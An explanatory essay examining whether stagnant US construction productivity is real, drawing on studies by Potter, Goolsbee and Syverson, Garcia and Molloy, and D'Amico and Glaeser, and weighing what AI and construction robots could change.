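# Construction productivity stagnation as evidence of physical-world limits on AI progress

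## Has construction in the United States really stopped becoming more productive?

American construction produces little more per hour of work than it did in the 1960s, while the economy as a whole produces about three times as much. Some people argue that if sixty years of better machines and then computers did so little for construction, AI may do little for it too, and that an industry that stays slow could hold back the growth of everything that depends on it. Sarte and Taylor (2025) make a similar sector-based argument about services in *Sectoral Determinants of Aggregate Productivity Growth*. They attribute slow overall growth to the middling productivity of services and expect little or no help from AI.

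Much of the evidence on construction comes from Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics and is a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Potter worked as a structural engineer and then at Katerra, a startup that raised billions to build housing in factories and went bankrupt, according to the notes to the Lumafield podcast episode *Why has manufacturing gotten dramatically cheaper for 200 years, and construction hasn't*. The argument about AI depends on the stagnation being real, but economists have doubted the figures for decades.

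### What the figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises only when output grows faster than those inputs combined. Some series measure output as value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus the materials and services it buys. A builder who sells a house for $400,000 after paying $200,000 for lumber, windows and subcontractors has added $200,000.

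These amounts are in dollars, and a dollar buys less each year, so statisticians divide them by a price index, called a deflator, to convert spending into a quantity of output. If spending on houses and the deflator both double, output has not changed. Most of the dispute about construction is about this step, because a deflator should compare the price of the same thing in two years, and builders rarely build the same thing twice.

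### From the whole industry down to single tasks

Potter's post *Trends in US Construction Productivity* (2026) reports that industry-wide, inflation-adjusted spending per hour of construction work was about the same in 2024 as in 1964, while output per hour in the whole economy roughly tripled. Construction productivity looks worse when measured by value added. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, puts the fall over the same years at more than 30%.

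Through the 1950s and well into the 1960s, productivity grew faster in construction than in the rest of the economy. By 1970 the industry's labour productivity and total factor productivity were both falling, and they continued to fall for half a century. A lack of equipment does not explain the decline, because Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that the industry's capital stock grew 7.8-fold in the seventy years after 1950, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. Manufacturing, which also assembles physical objects, raised its labour productivity more than ninefold over the same period.

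Productivity figures for the entire industry combine highways, hospitals and houses, so it helps to look at houses alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that building 100 square feet of new house took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and 82 in 1969. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter, 2025) puts the modern figure at about 86.5 hours. The comparison is rough because the modern figure comes from estimating guides, which contractors use to price jobs, and because today's houses have more bathrooms, better insulation and more metal hardware to resist wind and earthquakes.

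The same guides list the hours and cost of individual jobs, and studies using them reach different results. Goodrum, Haas and Glover (2002) compared about 200 tasks in the guides for 1976 and 1998. Output per hour improved in 107 of them, did not change in 64 and declined in 30. The average gain was 31%, or roughly 1.2% a year. Potter compared 40 tasks using data for 1954, 1985 and 2003 from RSMeans, one of these guides, and found no average improvement in how much material a worker installs in an hour. The cost of the tasks rose on average about as fast as consumer prices. Potter also lists among his lessons, in Marginal Revolution's *Brian Potter on what he has learned writing Construction Physics* (2025), that construction tasks have on average not become cheaper since at least the 1950s.

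The two samples cover different tasks and different years, so they may both be right. Even so, the gains Goodrum found may not have made whole buildings faster to build. Garcia and Molloy (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, point out in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* that the tasks needed to build a house change over time. If crews get faster at the old tasks but builders add new, slower ones or take more safety precautions, a house may take as long to build as before. Garcia and Molloy therefore prefer to compare the cost of complete houses.

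### How a flat figure can hide progress

Potter's 2026 post examines two ways the statistics could miss real improvement. One is a change in the output mix, the proportions of different kinds of building built in a given year. Suppose a small house takes 1,000 hours of labour and a large one takes 1,500. If builders go from building equal numbers of each to building three large houses for every small one, the average house takes 1,375 hours instead of 1,250. Houses built per hour fall by 9%, even though builders have not become slower at building either kind.

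Steven Allen's 1985 study, summarised in Noahpinion's *What happened to construction productivity*, traced much of the measured decline between 1968 and 1978 to a shift from large commercial and industrial projects to single-family houses. About half of the decline also disappeared when Allen used different prices, so part of the downturn around 1970 is probably a measurement artefact. The same shift cannot explain the decades since, because single-family building has not kept growing as a share of construction, as Garcia and Molloy note.

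Potter's other example concerns the deflator. Finished buildings differ so much that most construction price indexes track the prices of what builders buy, such as lumber, steel and carpenters' labour. If a builder finds a way to put up the same house with 25% less of everything and sells it for 25% less, the index does not change, because wages and material prices are the same. A statistician using that index would therefore record the 25% drop in spending as a 25% drop in output. Hours have also fallen by 25%, so output per hour appears unchanged, even though it has risen by a third because the builder puts up the same house with three quarters of the labour.

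This problem affects the official figures less than the example suggests. Garcia and Molloy estimate that statisticians apply such input indexes to less than a quarter of construction output, and that the resulting error since 1987 is probably under 0.1 percentage points a year.

Counting houses instead of dollars avoids deflators but has its own problems. New single-family homes grew from around 1,500 square feet to over 2,500 during the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, so homes per worker, the measure that D'Amico and co-authors use, would fall even if crews worked at a constant pace. Renovation distorts the measure further, because employment figures for residential construction often include people who renovate existing homes. Potter reports that renovation's share of residential construction spending has roughly doubled since 1970, to nearly half. If workers divided about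 as the spending did, the share building new homes fell from three quarters to one half, which alone would cut homes per worker by a third.

### How much could the statistics have missed?

In principle, the choice of price index can greatly change measured construction productivity. Goolsbee and Syverson show that from 1950 to 1969 construction prices and prices in general rose at the same rate, about 2.4% a year. After 1970 prices in general rose by 3.4% a year and construction prices by 5.5%. If construction spending is deflated with the general index instead of the construction index, the decline in productivity disappears and construction nearly keeps pace with the whole economy. But the general index would count price increases above inflation as extra output. A barber who gives as many haircuts an hour as in 1970, but whose prices have risen faster than inflation, would look more productive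 every year. Whether construction productivity really declined therefore depends on whether the price of the same building really rose as fast as the construction index.

Goolsbee and Syverson looked for an ordinary cause of the rise and found little. Material prices followed general inflation, construction pay grew only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than pay elsewhere, and profit margins hardly moved. So either builders now use more labour and materials for each unit of building, or buildings have improved in ways the index doesn't measure. Goolsbee and Syverson think input prices count against the second explanation, since better buildings should need more expensive inputs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an index that tracks the price of each material separately doesn't register a switch to a more expensive one. A builder who switches from laminate countertops to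 granite pays more even if neither material's price has changed.

A better approach is to measure quality directly, as Garcia and Molloy try to do. They mainly examine the Census Bureau's price index for new single-family houses. Statisticians use this index to deflate nearly half of all construction output, including houses and several other kinds of building. It adjusts for floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and some other features, but not for flooring, countertops or window insulation.

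Garcia and Molloy used the RSMeans guides for 1987 and 2019 to price eight model houses, from economy to luxury, holding fixed many of the features missing from the Census index. The cost rose by 3.2% a year on average, the same as the index, which suggests that the index missed almost nothing. Houses built in the 2000s and 2010s use almost 25% less energy than houses from the 1970s and 1980s, a saving they put at about 0.2% of the structure's value for each year of progress. As a deliberately extreme case, they assumed that no new house was of high quality in 1987 and every one was in 2019. Houses that tax assessors rate as high quality sell for about 18% more than similar ones, so under this assumption the index would have overstated price rises by about 0.5 percentage points a year.

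Garcia and Molloy's largest estimate is that unmeasured improvements in quality could have hidden at most 0.8 percentage points a year of productivity growth in single-family building. It comes from a method that the economist Emily Oster devised for judging how much unseen factors might matter. The logarithm of the price rose by 1.19 between houses of the 1970s and 1980s and houses of the 2000s and 2010s. Adjusting for size, bathrooms and other visible features reduces the rise to 0.99 and increases the share of price differences explained from 48% to 66%. Garcia and Molloy then assume that unseen features would increase that share to 86%, and that each added percentage point would reduce the price rise by as much as before. This brings the rise down to 0.77, or from 3.4% a year to 2.6%. The same method applied to a second set of house sales gives only 0.2 percentage points.

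A gain of 0.8% a year is not small if it is real, because it compounds to about 29% over the 32 years that Garcia and Molloy study. It would reach about 49% over fifty years, though their estimate does not go back that far. The effect is weaker for construction as a whole, because much of the sector uses other deflators. Garcia and Molloy add up every source of error they could identify, on generous assumptions, and get about 0.6 percentage points a year, which turns the official decline of 0.45% a year from 1987 to 2019 into growth of 0.13%.

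Physical counts can be used to check productivity without a price index. Goolsbee and Syverson divided completed homes by employees in housing construction, using data from 1990 onwards that leave out renovation. Single-family builders completed 2.63 houses per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses also got larger, so square feet per employee is a fairer measure. It rose about 0.5% a year for single-family houses, compared with 2.0% for labour productivity in the whole economy. For apartments, they found no significant trend in square feet per employee.

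These counts must miss most of the labour. The average single-family employee in the series completes 7,120 square feet a year, which at Potter's figure of 86.5 hours per 100 square feet would take over 6,000 hours, about three times what a full-time employee works. The rest of the work is presumably done by subcontractors such as roofers and electricians, so the series would move if builders changed how much they subcontract, even if efficiency stayed the same. Garcia and Molloy instead divided new floor space by all construction workers, state by state, from 1980 to 2019. Even after adding the full 0.8% a year for missed quality, they found an average decline of about 0.6% a year. Their denominator is too broad, since it includes people who build offices and roads, but the result shows how much the answer depends on which workers are counted.

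Goolsbee and Syverson's evidence on materials adds less. Output per unit of purchased materials and services rose until the late 1960s and then fell for fifty years, much like output per worker. But both measures use the same suspect deflator for output, so an error in it would lower both. Purchases from outside the industry also fell from about 60% of its revenue in the early 1950s to 49% in the late 2010s, a comparison that needs no deflator. Goolsbee and Syverson interpret this as builders doing more themselves because they had become worse at turning materials into buildings. Less use of subcontractors could also explain some of the fall, since the national accounts treat a subcontractor's work as a purchase.

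Some errors make construction look more productive than it is. For example, builders do not report the hours of undocumented workers, and Noahpinion argues that these missing hours inflate measured productivity. The number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States tripled between 1990 and 2017, so this error may well have grown.

ENR's *Productivity gains found in new data* reported on a BLS study that used better prices for finished work and found gains in several parts of the industry. Noahpinion cites BLS figures in which productivity rose by over 70% in industrial building between the mid-2000s and 2015, and doubled in apartment building in a decade. When the BLS ran the numbers again in 2020, most of those gains had disappeared. Builders would not gain that much skill in ten years and lose it in the next five, so swings this large look like measurement error.

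The size of any decline is therefore still uncertain. Goolsbee and Syverson's series falls by about 1% a year after 1970. Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated* puts the decline from 1990 to 2024 at 1.0% a year in the official data and 0.3% after removing likely errors, while Garcia and Molloy's corrected figure is very slightly positive. The gap with other industries is much harder to attribute to errors. In Garcia and Molloy's comparison, services had the slowest productivity growth of the other major industries between 1987 and 2019, but still improved by 1.2% a year. Even the most favorable calculation for single-family houses, which adds the full 0.8% of missed quality improvement to the 0.5% growth in square feet per employee, gives 1.3% a year, about two thirds of the rate for the whole economy.

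## Why has building not become more efficient?

There are two main explanations for the gap between construction and other industries. Potter thinks it comes mostly from the work itself, because every site is different, buildings are produced in small numbers and their parts are heavy to move. A group of economists including Leonardo D'Amico and Edward Glaeser puts more weight on land-use regulation, the rules on what owners may build on a plot and how they get permission. The difference matters for the argument about AI because a better machine might cope with an awkward site but can't make a zoning board approve a project.

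### Work that rarely repeats

Factories usually become more efficient as they make more of the same thing. In 1936 Theodore Wright described this in aircraft manufacturing, where labour hours per plane fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled. If each doubling multiplies the unit cost by b, the xth unit costs x^(log₂ b) times as much as the first. This relationship is called a learning curve, and b is between 0.6 and 0.9 for most production.

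Potter's post *Where are my damn learning curves?* applies learning curves to American housing. The country had about 45 million homes in 1950 and has built over 100 million since, which is about 1.7 doublings. Even if each doubling cut costs by only 10%, a house should now cost about 17% less to build, yet building costs have risen at least as fast as inflation.

Crews learn during a job. A 1965 United Nations report collected studies of repetitive building work from a dozen countries, and in most of them the work got faster with repetition. On one project of identical apartment blocks, later floors and later blocks went up faster than earlier ones, but the crew lost some speed whenever it started a new block. On another project, a one-week Easter closure set productivity back significantly. Most builders face a much bigger change between jobs, with a new site, owner, design and team, so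 Potter concludes that the industry keeps restarting its learning curve.

Some of this variation comes from nature. Plots differ in size, slope and orientation to the sun, and regions differ in soil, temperature, wind and earthquake risk. Some comes from government. Around 20,000 jurisdictions in the United States issue building permits, each with its own requirements. In the Aspen paper on labour productivity, Potter finds little evidence for the common idea that buyers' demand for unique homes is a major obstacle.

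Lost learning may not explain much, though. A saving of 17% over seventy years is only about 0.25% a year. If b were 0.6, the fastest rate in the usual range, the saving would be about 1.2% a year, while labour productivity in manufacturing grew by roughly 3% a year. Housing hasn't doubled its cumulative output many times since 1950, so it would have fallen behind manufacturing even if it had learned at a normal rate.

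### Small volumes, heavy parts and cheap materials

A manufacturer can spread the cost of a specialised machine over many more units than a builder can. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones a year, but builders complete only around 1 million single-family homes, and far fewer of most other kinds of building. Builders also gain less from making each unit larger. Doubling the materials and labour in a power plant more than doubles the electricity it produces, but Potter argues that doubling the size of a building only gives you twice as much building.

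Moving the work into a factory creates new costs. The manufacturer has to divide the building into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them to survive the journey, and then join them at the site. Because the pieces are bulky, a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. Mobile-home makers therefore run dozens of factories around the country, each serving a small market, and lose much of the advantage of scale.

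Katerra, the company where Potter worked, spent heavily trying to overcome these problems. TBPN Digest's *Why construction productivity keeps falling* (2025), a summary of an interview with Potter, describes a $2.3 billion failure and attributes it to one-off projects, each on a different site. One bankruptcy is weak evidence for that explanation, since a company can also fail because it is badly run or grows too fast.

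According to Goldman Sachs, prefabrication supplied about a third of new homes each year at its peak between 1960 and 1970, and supplies about 5% now. Factories probably would not have lost so much of the market if they could build ordinary houses much more cheaply than on-site builders.

Manufactured homes, formerly called mobile homes, are a partial exception because they cost less. Workers still do much of the work by hand, so Potter attributes much of the saving to a stable process that the factory can keep improving. But manufactured homes come under a federal building code, while most other houses come under state and local codes, so some of the benefit of a stable process may come from having one set of rules.

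Materials make up about half the cost of building a single-family home, and there is little room to make them cheaper. Lumber, drywall and concrete already come from large, efficient factories and cost about as little per pound as anything people make. This limits how far the price of a house can fall and also holds back labour productivity, because a new material that saves work has to compete with a very cheap old one. Many builders would like to replace drywall, which takes a long time to install, but every alternative so far has cost substantially more.

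### Why builders avoid new methods

A builder who finds a better method still has to get many separate companies to use it. Subcontractors do most of the work on a typical project, often with little coordination. The drawings leave out much of what they need to know, so they rely on informal standards and experience. For example, an electrician knows roughly where the plumber will run the pipes because plumbers usually put them in similar places.

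This arrangement saves a lot of design work as long as everyone builds in the usual way. A new method needs more detailed drawings and extra training, and a misunderstanding can send the project far over budget. Suppose a new wall system saves 5% on nine projects out of ten but adds 50% to the cost of the tenth. The average cost would rise by 0.5%. A small builder might not survive the tenth project, so even a method that saved money on average could be too risky to try.

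Fragmentation might therefore slow improvement even where the physical work could be done better. But this explanation doesn't account for why the industry is so fragmented, or why it once seemed to improve much faster.

### The post-war boom and the case against regulation

Construction productivity rose quickly after the Second World War, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that construction cannot improve. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) finds that homes built per construction worker stagnated from 1900 to 1940, boomed after the war and plummeted after 1970. An earlier version (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2024) shows that homes per worker often grew faster than cars per worker during the boom. By 2022, however, an employee of a general building contractor produced about 0.98 homes a year, almost the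 same as the 0.96 in 1939. Cars per worker rose from about 4.8 to 25 over nearly the same period.

Homes per worker is a rough measure, because changes in house size and renovation distort it, but the boom is too large to dismiss. The boom also fits Potter's finding that building costs have kept up with inflation for as long as records exist. Wages rose faster than prices after the war, so builders could keep costs in line with inflation only by using less labour per house.

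D'Amico and colleagues think land-use regulation ended the boom, and they built a model of how it could have. In the model, a regulator approves a project of b homes with probability (b̄/b)^ρ, where b̄ is a size small enough to be certain of approval and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the regulator is. If ρ is 0, size doesn't affect the odds of approval. If ρ is 0.5, a 100-home project is half as likely to be approved as a 25-home project. Stricter rules therefore lead developers to propose smaller projects.

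Smaller projects then lead to smaller firms, because each extra project is harder to supervise than the last. A developer can supervise two sites of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred sites of two. Small firms have less reason to invest in better methods. A $1 million design system adds $100 to the cost of each house for a firm that builds 10,000 houses, but $10,000 for a firm that builds 100.

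Not every kind of regulation has this effect. If governments make it expensive to start a construction company, fewer companies enter and the survivors grow larger, which gives them more reason to invest. In the model, the stagnation therefore comes from rules that apply to each project, and D'Amico and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why manufacturing could keep improving as regulation grew.

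Construction firms and projects are small. Two-fifths of workers in new single-family construction are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% in manufacturing. The largest builders of the 1960s put up thousands of homes on each tract of more than 5,000 acres. In a sample of 3,600 parcels that developers bought between 2013 and 2018, the median was seven acres. Since 1970, patents per employee have fallen in construction but risen sharply in manufacturing, and manufacturers spend at least ten times as large a share of their revenue on research as construction firms do.

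Firm size is also closely related to productivity. Homebuilders with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that if half of this relationship is causal, homebuilders would be about 60% more productive with the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing. The one-half figure is a guess, and they acknowledge that causation runs both ways, since firms that are good at building tend to grow. Large builders may also look more productive because they hire more subcontractors, whose workers are not counted as the builders' employees. A 60% gain spread over fifty years is a little under 1% a year, which would be a big improvement but would not match manufacturing.

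The direct evidence on regulation points the same way, but the effects are smaller. D'Amico and colleagues compare places using an index of how strictly each place regulates land use. When one place is stricter than another by about as much as San Francisco is stricter than Atlanta, large firms' share of employment in building construction is one-third lower, and revenue per employee across all construction firms is just over 5% lower. The productivity gap could be larger than the revenue gap, because builders in stricter places may charge more for the same work.

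A shortage of land, as well as regulation, may explain why projects shrank. Conversable Economist's *Why Is Productivity Falling in the US Construction Sector* (2025) points out that many urban areas ran out of nearly empty land for large developments decades ago. Between 1980 and 2019, productivity in single-family building fell most in places with long permitting times, which supports the regulatory explanation. But it also fell more in places that did more of their building in the urban core, where there is little empty land.

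Another possible explanation for the timing is that productivity rose while builders were adopting new machines and stalled once most had them. Most of the main machines on building sites, such as bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes, have been available since the 1950s. Goldman Sachs reports that machinery's share of construction costs rose from 4% in 1948 to 12% in 1968, then fell to 10% in the 1970s and stayed there. This explanation would explain the end of the boom without any change in regulation, but not why so little has replaced those machines. Small firms that do no research could be part of the reason.

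### What happened in other countries

International data can help test these explanations. If American regulation is the main problem, countries with different rules should have done better, whereas a physical problem should make construction struggle everywhere. Potter's *Stagnant Construction Productivity Is a Worldwide Problem* makes this comparison with the KLEMS databases, which record each industry's output and its inputs of capital, labour, energy, materials and services in dozens of countries.

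Goldman Sachs finds that construction productivity has stagnated or declined in many advanced economies while productivity in the wider economy grew. In the Aspen paper, Potter reports similar trends around the world. The decline has been most severe in the United States.

Physical limits alone do not explain why the United States did worst, since builders in other countries also deal with slopes, soil and heavy materials. The American decline fits better with D'Amico and colleagues' account, especially as Goldman Sachs finds that the United States tightened land-use regulation more than any other country in the G10, a group of large advanced economies. However, some of those countries may have been catching up by adopting machines and methods that American builders already used.

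American rules do not easily explain weak construction productivity in other countries. Those countries may have tightened their own regulations, or they may face the same physical limits. A slowdown in the wider economy could also have contributed. *Trends of productivity growth in the construction industry* uses KLEMS data for 1971 to 2005 and finds that labour productivity growth slowed across industries, including construction, in all the major developed economies except Britain.

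Goldman Sachs estimates from a comparison of countries that tighter regulation since the 1960s has reduced American construction productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Over roughly the same period, productivity fell by 0.6% a year in construction and rose by 1.6% in the wider economy, a gap of 2.2 points. On this estimate, tighter regulation accounts for about a third of the gap, and without the tightening construction productivity would have been almost flat.

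Regulation seems more likely to be part of the explanation than all of it. It could help explain why the decline in productivity was worst in the United States, but something else would have to account for most of the gap between construction and other industries.

### High costs and slow improvement

Some well-known examples of bad regulation explain why building is expensive in particular places, but not why it fails to improve. A townhouse in San Francisco or New York costs nearly twice as much to build as a single-family house in Houston or Dallas. New York's Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile, compared with $327 million a mile for similar tunnelling in Berlin. Potter blames New York's high building costs partly on strict crane rules and on liability law that raises insurance costs. Potter also blames America's high transit costs partly on agencies that outsource design and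 manage contractors badly.

If New York fixed all of this, its costs could fall a great deal, but only once. Builders would then need better methods each year to keep improving. A rule that adds 20% to the cost of every building lowers productivity once, but it doesn't cause a continuing decline unless it keeps getting stricter or discourages new methods.

In *Where Is Housing Slow to Build, And Is It Getting Slower?*, D'Amico, Soltas and Wang (2026) studied permit records from 60 cities between 2000 and 2025. A typical 20-unit apartment building takes 4.6 years from application to completion in coastal cities such as Los Angeles and New York, but two years in cities such as Raleigh and Phoenix. Time spent waiting for a permit explains 30 to 43% of the difference between the slowest and fastest cities, so most of the difference arises after approval. Permitting has also become steadily slower,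 while total project time has gone up and down with the economy. A longer wait for a permit costs the developer money, but it doesn't by itself add hours of labour on the site. It would reduce labour productivity mainly by keeping projects and firms small, as in D'Amico and colleagues' model.

Other institutions slow improvement more directly. Many building codes specify how to build something instead of how well it must perform, which makes new methods harder to introduce. Rules for tall buildings made of large timber beams took over a decade to enter the model code that most states adapt, and some states still use its 2012 or 2015 version. Plumbers' unions have lobbied against plastic pipe, which is cheaper than copper and easier for non-plumbers to install.

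Competition also does less than usual to spread good methods. In many industries, productive firms take business from less productive ones, but Goolsbee and Syverson find that states with more productive builders do not gain a larger share of American construction and, if anything, lose share. The reason may be partly physical, since a builder in Texas can't ship a finished house to San Francisco, and partly that San Francisco makes it hard for anyone to build there.

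Differences in ground and climate, the weight of building parts and the low cost of ordinary materials are physical obstacles that changing the law would not remove. Permitting rules, local codes, small projects and the division of work among subcontractors are institutional obstacles. Low volume has both kinds of cause, because people need far fewer houses than phones and regulation limits how many houses builders can put up. An AI system that could plan for every difference between sites would help with the physical obstacles, and perhaps with the lack of knowledge that makes subcontractors wary of new methods. It would do much less about institutional obstacles such as a project confined to a seven-acre parcel or a two-year wait for approval.

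Institutional obstacles may also be hard to remove. Potter (2026) argues in *How Do Building Codes Affect the Price of Housing?* that builders would still face constraints without a building code. Insurers and mortgage lenders already set their own requirements, and Potter expects these to matter more where the law demands less. Architects and engineers would also remain legally responsible for their designs, so they would still have reasons to be cautious about untried methods.

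## Can AI and robots do what earlier building machines could not?

Inventors have tried to automate building work since at least 1853, when Isaac Hussey invented a machine for plastering walls. *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?* (Potter 2026) examines what people attempted after that and what lasted. Potter had the AI model Claude go through more than 5,600 issues of three trade journals, from the mid-19th century to the early 1980s, and flag every case of a machine taking over a construction task. Claude also searched the web and the archives of a construction robotics association. Potter did not count cases by year or type, so the results show a broad pattern but no success rate.

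Potter counts a task as automated if a machine does a substantial part of it without a person directing each movement. A machine that lays asphalt qualifies even if a driver watches it, but cranes and power tools do not, because an operator controls everything they do. The study therefore leaves out much of the equipment that saved labour on building sites in the twentieth century and covers only the kind of automation that AI might change.

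Automation succeeded almost only where builders could move a task into a factory, or where a task on site was already like factory work. Workers mixed concrete with shovels through most of the 19th century, but the plant at the Hoover Dam measured out the ingredients automatically. Since the late 19th century, machines in steel shops have drilled beams, welded pipe seams and painted finished sections. On site, automation worked when a machine could follow a simple path and repeat one motion, as a road paver does. Melenbrink, Werfel and Menges (2020) describe a similar pattern in *On-site autonomous construction robots*, with companies concentrating on earthmoving machines and prefabrication.

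### Why bricklaying was so hard to automate

Potter's earlier essay *Where are the robotic bricklayers* describes more than a century of attempts to automate bricklaying. The task seems as easy to automate as paving, since a mason sets thousands of nearly identical bricks in the same way. Inventors patented bricklaying machines in 1899, 1904 and 1924, and a machine called the Motor Mason worked in much the same way in 1967, but none became a commercial success. These machines squeezed out mortar and put down a brick at regular intervals, without sensing anything around them.

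Mortar was the main problem for earlier bricklaying machines. It changes consistency as it moves and varies from batch to batch, so a brick does not always settle in the same position. Masons keep checking whether the wall is level and adjust each brick, which a machine repeating a fixed motion cannot do. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers designed robot arms with sensors to make these adjustments, but few became prototypes, and many of the designs avoided mortar altogether.

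A later robot called SAM did reach commercial sites in 2015. At its best it laid bricks about five times as fast as a person, but masons had to clean the joints behind it and a technician had to stay on site. It couldn't turn corners, and on short walls it had trouble beating human masons. On one job the masons unexpectedly changed the size of the bricks, and someone had to remake the digital map SAM used to place each brick. On another, the wall had too little bracing for SAM's heavy platform, which slowed the whole project.

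Better AI could redraw a brick map almost at once and might learn to judge wet mortar. But a machine that lifts heavy blocks quickly has to be big and expensive no matter how good its software is, and it competes with masons who already work quickly.

### What Potter expected of AI in 2022

In *Brian Potter*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview that appears to date from autumn 2022, Potter expected AI and computer vision to let robots take over site tasks one at a time. The example was a small wheeled robot that draws the positions of walls on a concrete floor. This is useful because crews often put walls in the wrong place and have to move them later.

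Potter also thought builders would have to redesign the parts of a building to suit machines. Bricks and lumber are small and light enough for one person to handle, so a machine that installs them has to imitate a person, which is difficult and expensive. Similarly, replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor did little for output until owners rearranged the whole factory around what motors could do. An equivalent in construction might be the insulated metal panel, a layer of insulation between two sheets of steel that locks into the next panel. It makes a very simple wall, though adding windows removes much of the advantage.

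Potter doubted that 3D printing would make buildings much cheaper. The printers of the time mostly made walls, which Potter put at 7 or 8% of a building's value and probably no more than 10%, so even free walls would save no more than that. A small crew can already put up the frame of a house quickly, so an expensive printer saves little. Printing would matter more if the same machine could also install windows, pipes and wiring, but ICON, which Potter took to be the largest American company in the field, seemed to be moving away from that.

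### Robots on building sites in 2026

Automation has gone furthest in excavation. Bedrock Robotics, founded in 2024 by former engineers of the self-driving car company Waymo, adds sensors and computers to ordinary excavators. In August, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported that the company's excavators were digging with empty cabs on projects for two large contractors, Sundt and Zachry. The company says this has been paid work since mid-August, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026).

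A site manager sets the plan, and the autonomous excavator works out its own movements as digging changes the ground, as Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) explains. If a person comes too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear. Earlier machines could not adjust to their surroundings like this, so paid digging without an operator is progress beyond Potter's historical pattern.

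Bedrock's machines still do a narrow kind of work. Digging a trench requires more exact control than moving earth across an open site, and Haydon, one of Bedrock's customers, has yet to test the machines on it. Bedrock's chief executive hopes to have at least a hundred machines in commercial operation by 2027, according to *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (O'Shei, 2026). Paid work shows that contractors will use the machines, but the effect on productivity depends on how much earth they move in an hour, how often they stop and what each job costs.

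Driving piles for a solar farm should also suit a machine, because the piles are alike and stand in long rows on open ground. Most indoor construction robots do one repetitive job. Swinerton's *Rise of the machines?* describes the contractor's use of one robot to mark out layouts and another for drywall. Some newer machines need less preparation. Architect Magazine's *Behind the Gloss* describes the Okibo EG7, a robot that scans a room and then plasters, sands or paints it without a preloaded digital plan. The magazine gives the robot's speed as 1,000 square feet an hour, about ten times that of manual work. That figure covers only the finishing itself, so the gain for a whole building would be much smaller.

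Inspection robots are at an earlier stage. Stanton (2026) reports in *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites* that the British contractor McLaren has tested four-legged robots on several sites and plans to use them more widely. The robots photograph and scan the work so that managers can compare it with the design. They don't build anything, but they could save labour indirectly if they catch mistakes before other crews cover them up.

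Surveys can make adoption look more advanced than it is. In a survey commissioned by the robot maker ABB, 55% of construction companies in the United States, Europe and China said they used robotics. A company with one layout robot could answer yes even if people did nearly all of its work by hand.

### Can robots do the handwork?

Much of the labour of building a house is in jobs such as running cable, fitting pipes and hanging doors. These jobs require hands that can feel resistance and adjust their grip, often in a cramped space. Humanoid robots seem the obvious choice for this work because they could use the same tools and materials as people.

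Robots have improved quickly at moving around. In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts alongside people at a televised gala in Beijing (Understanding AI, *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*). Handling objects has been harder. An MIT professor told Liao (2026), in *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping*, that the main challenge was touch, force and control in the real world, more than bigger models or faster computers. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, a report from a robotics conference in Boston, notes that one humanoid can tidy a living room by itself but concludes that humanoids are still far from doing many different jobs on command.

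Some roboticists doubt that more training will fix this. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that current designs will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars or more being spent on training them. He expects plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. That would fit Potter's remark that a cart is far easier to build than a pair of mechanical legs.

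Poor dexterity limits robots in 2026, but that may change. AI systems that do much of the robotics research could find better sensors, hands or training methods. So in judging the argument about construction, it's worth asking what would happen if robots could do all of the work.

### How much would robot labour save?

Construction makes up roughly 60% of the price of a new American home, and labour is about half of that. On a home that sells for $500,000, construction costs about $300,000, of which about $150,000 is labour. The remaining $200,000 or so covers land, financing, fees, profit and other costs.

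| Cost of robots compared with the workers they replace | Saving on a $500,000 home | New price | Fall in price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same | $0 | $500,000 | 0% |
| Half | $75,000 | $425,000 | 15% |
| Nothing | $150,000 | $350,000 | 30% |

A 30% cut would matter a great deal to buyers, but the prices of many manufactured goods have fallen much more. The calculation also assumes that buyers get the whole saving. In a city that allows few new homes, buyers may bid the price back up, and landowners would then get much of the saving.

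Labour productivity would rise far more than prices fell. Suppose the $150,000 pays for 3,000 hours of work at $50 an hour, and robots take over nine tenths of it. People then work 300 hours on each house, so output per hour rises tenfold. But if the robots cost $135,000 per house, the builder still spends $150,000 on labour and robots together, so total factor productivity has not changed and the house is no cheaper. If the robots cost only $60,000, the builder needs half as much labour and capital for the same house, so total factor productivity doubles and the price falls by 15%.

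Houses can also get cheaper without any rise in construction's total factor productivity. If robot factories improve and the price of robots halves, a builder may use the same number of robots and hours of labor per house as before. The house would cost less, but statisticians would credit the productivity gain to robot makers.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt that replacing workers with machines will by itself cut costs. Potter (2021) points out in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories* that countries use different mixes of labour and machinery, and different amounts of prefabrication, but mostly end up with similar building costs. Robots would break this pattern only if they became much cheaper than the workers they replaced.

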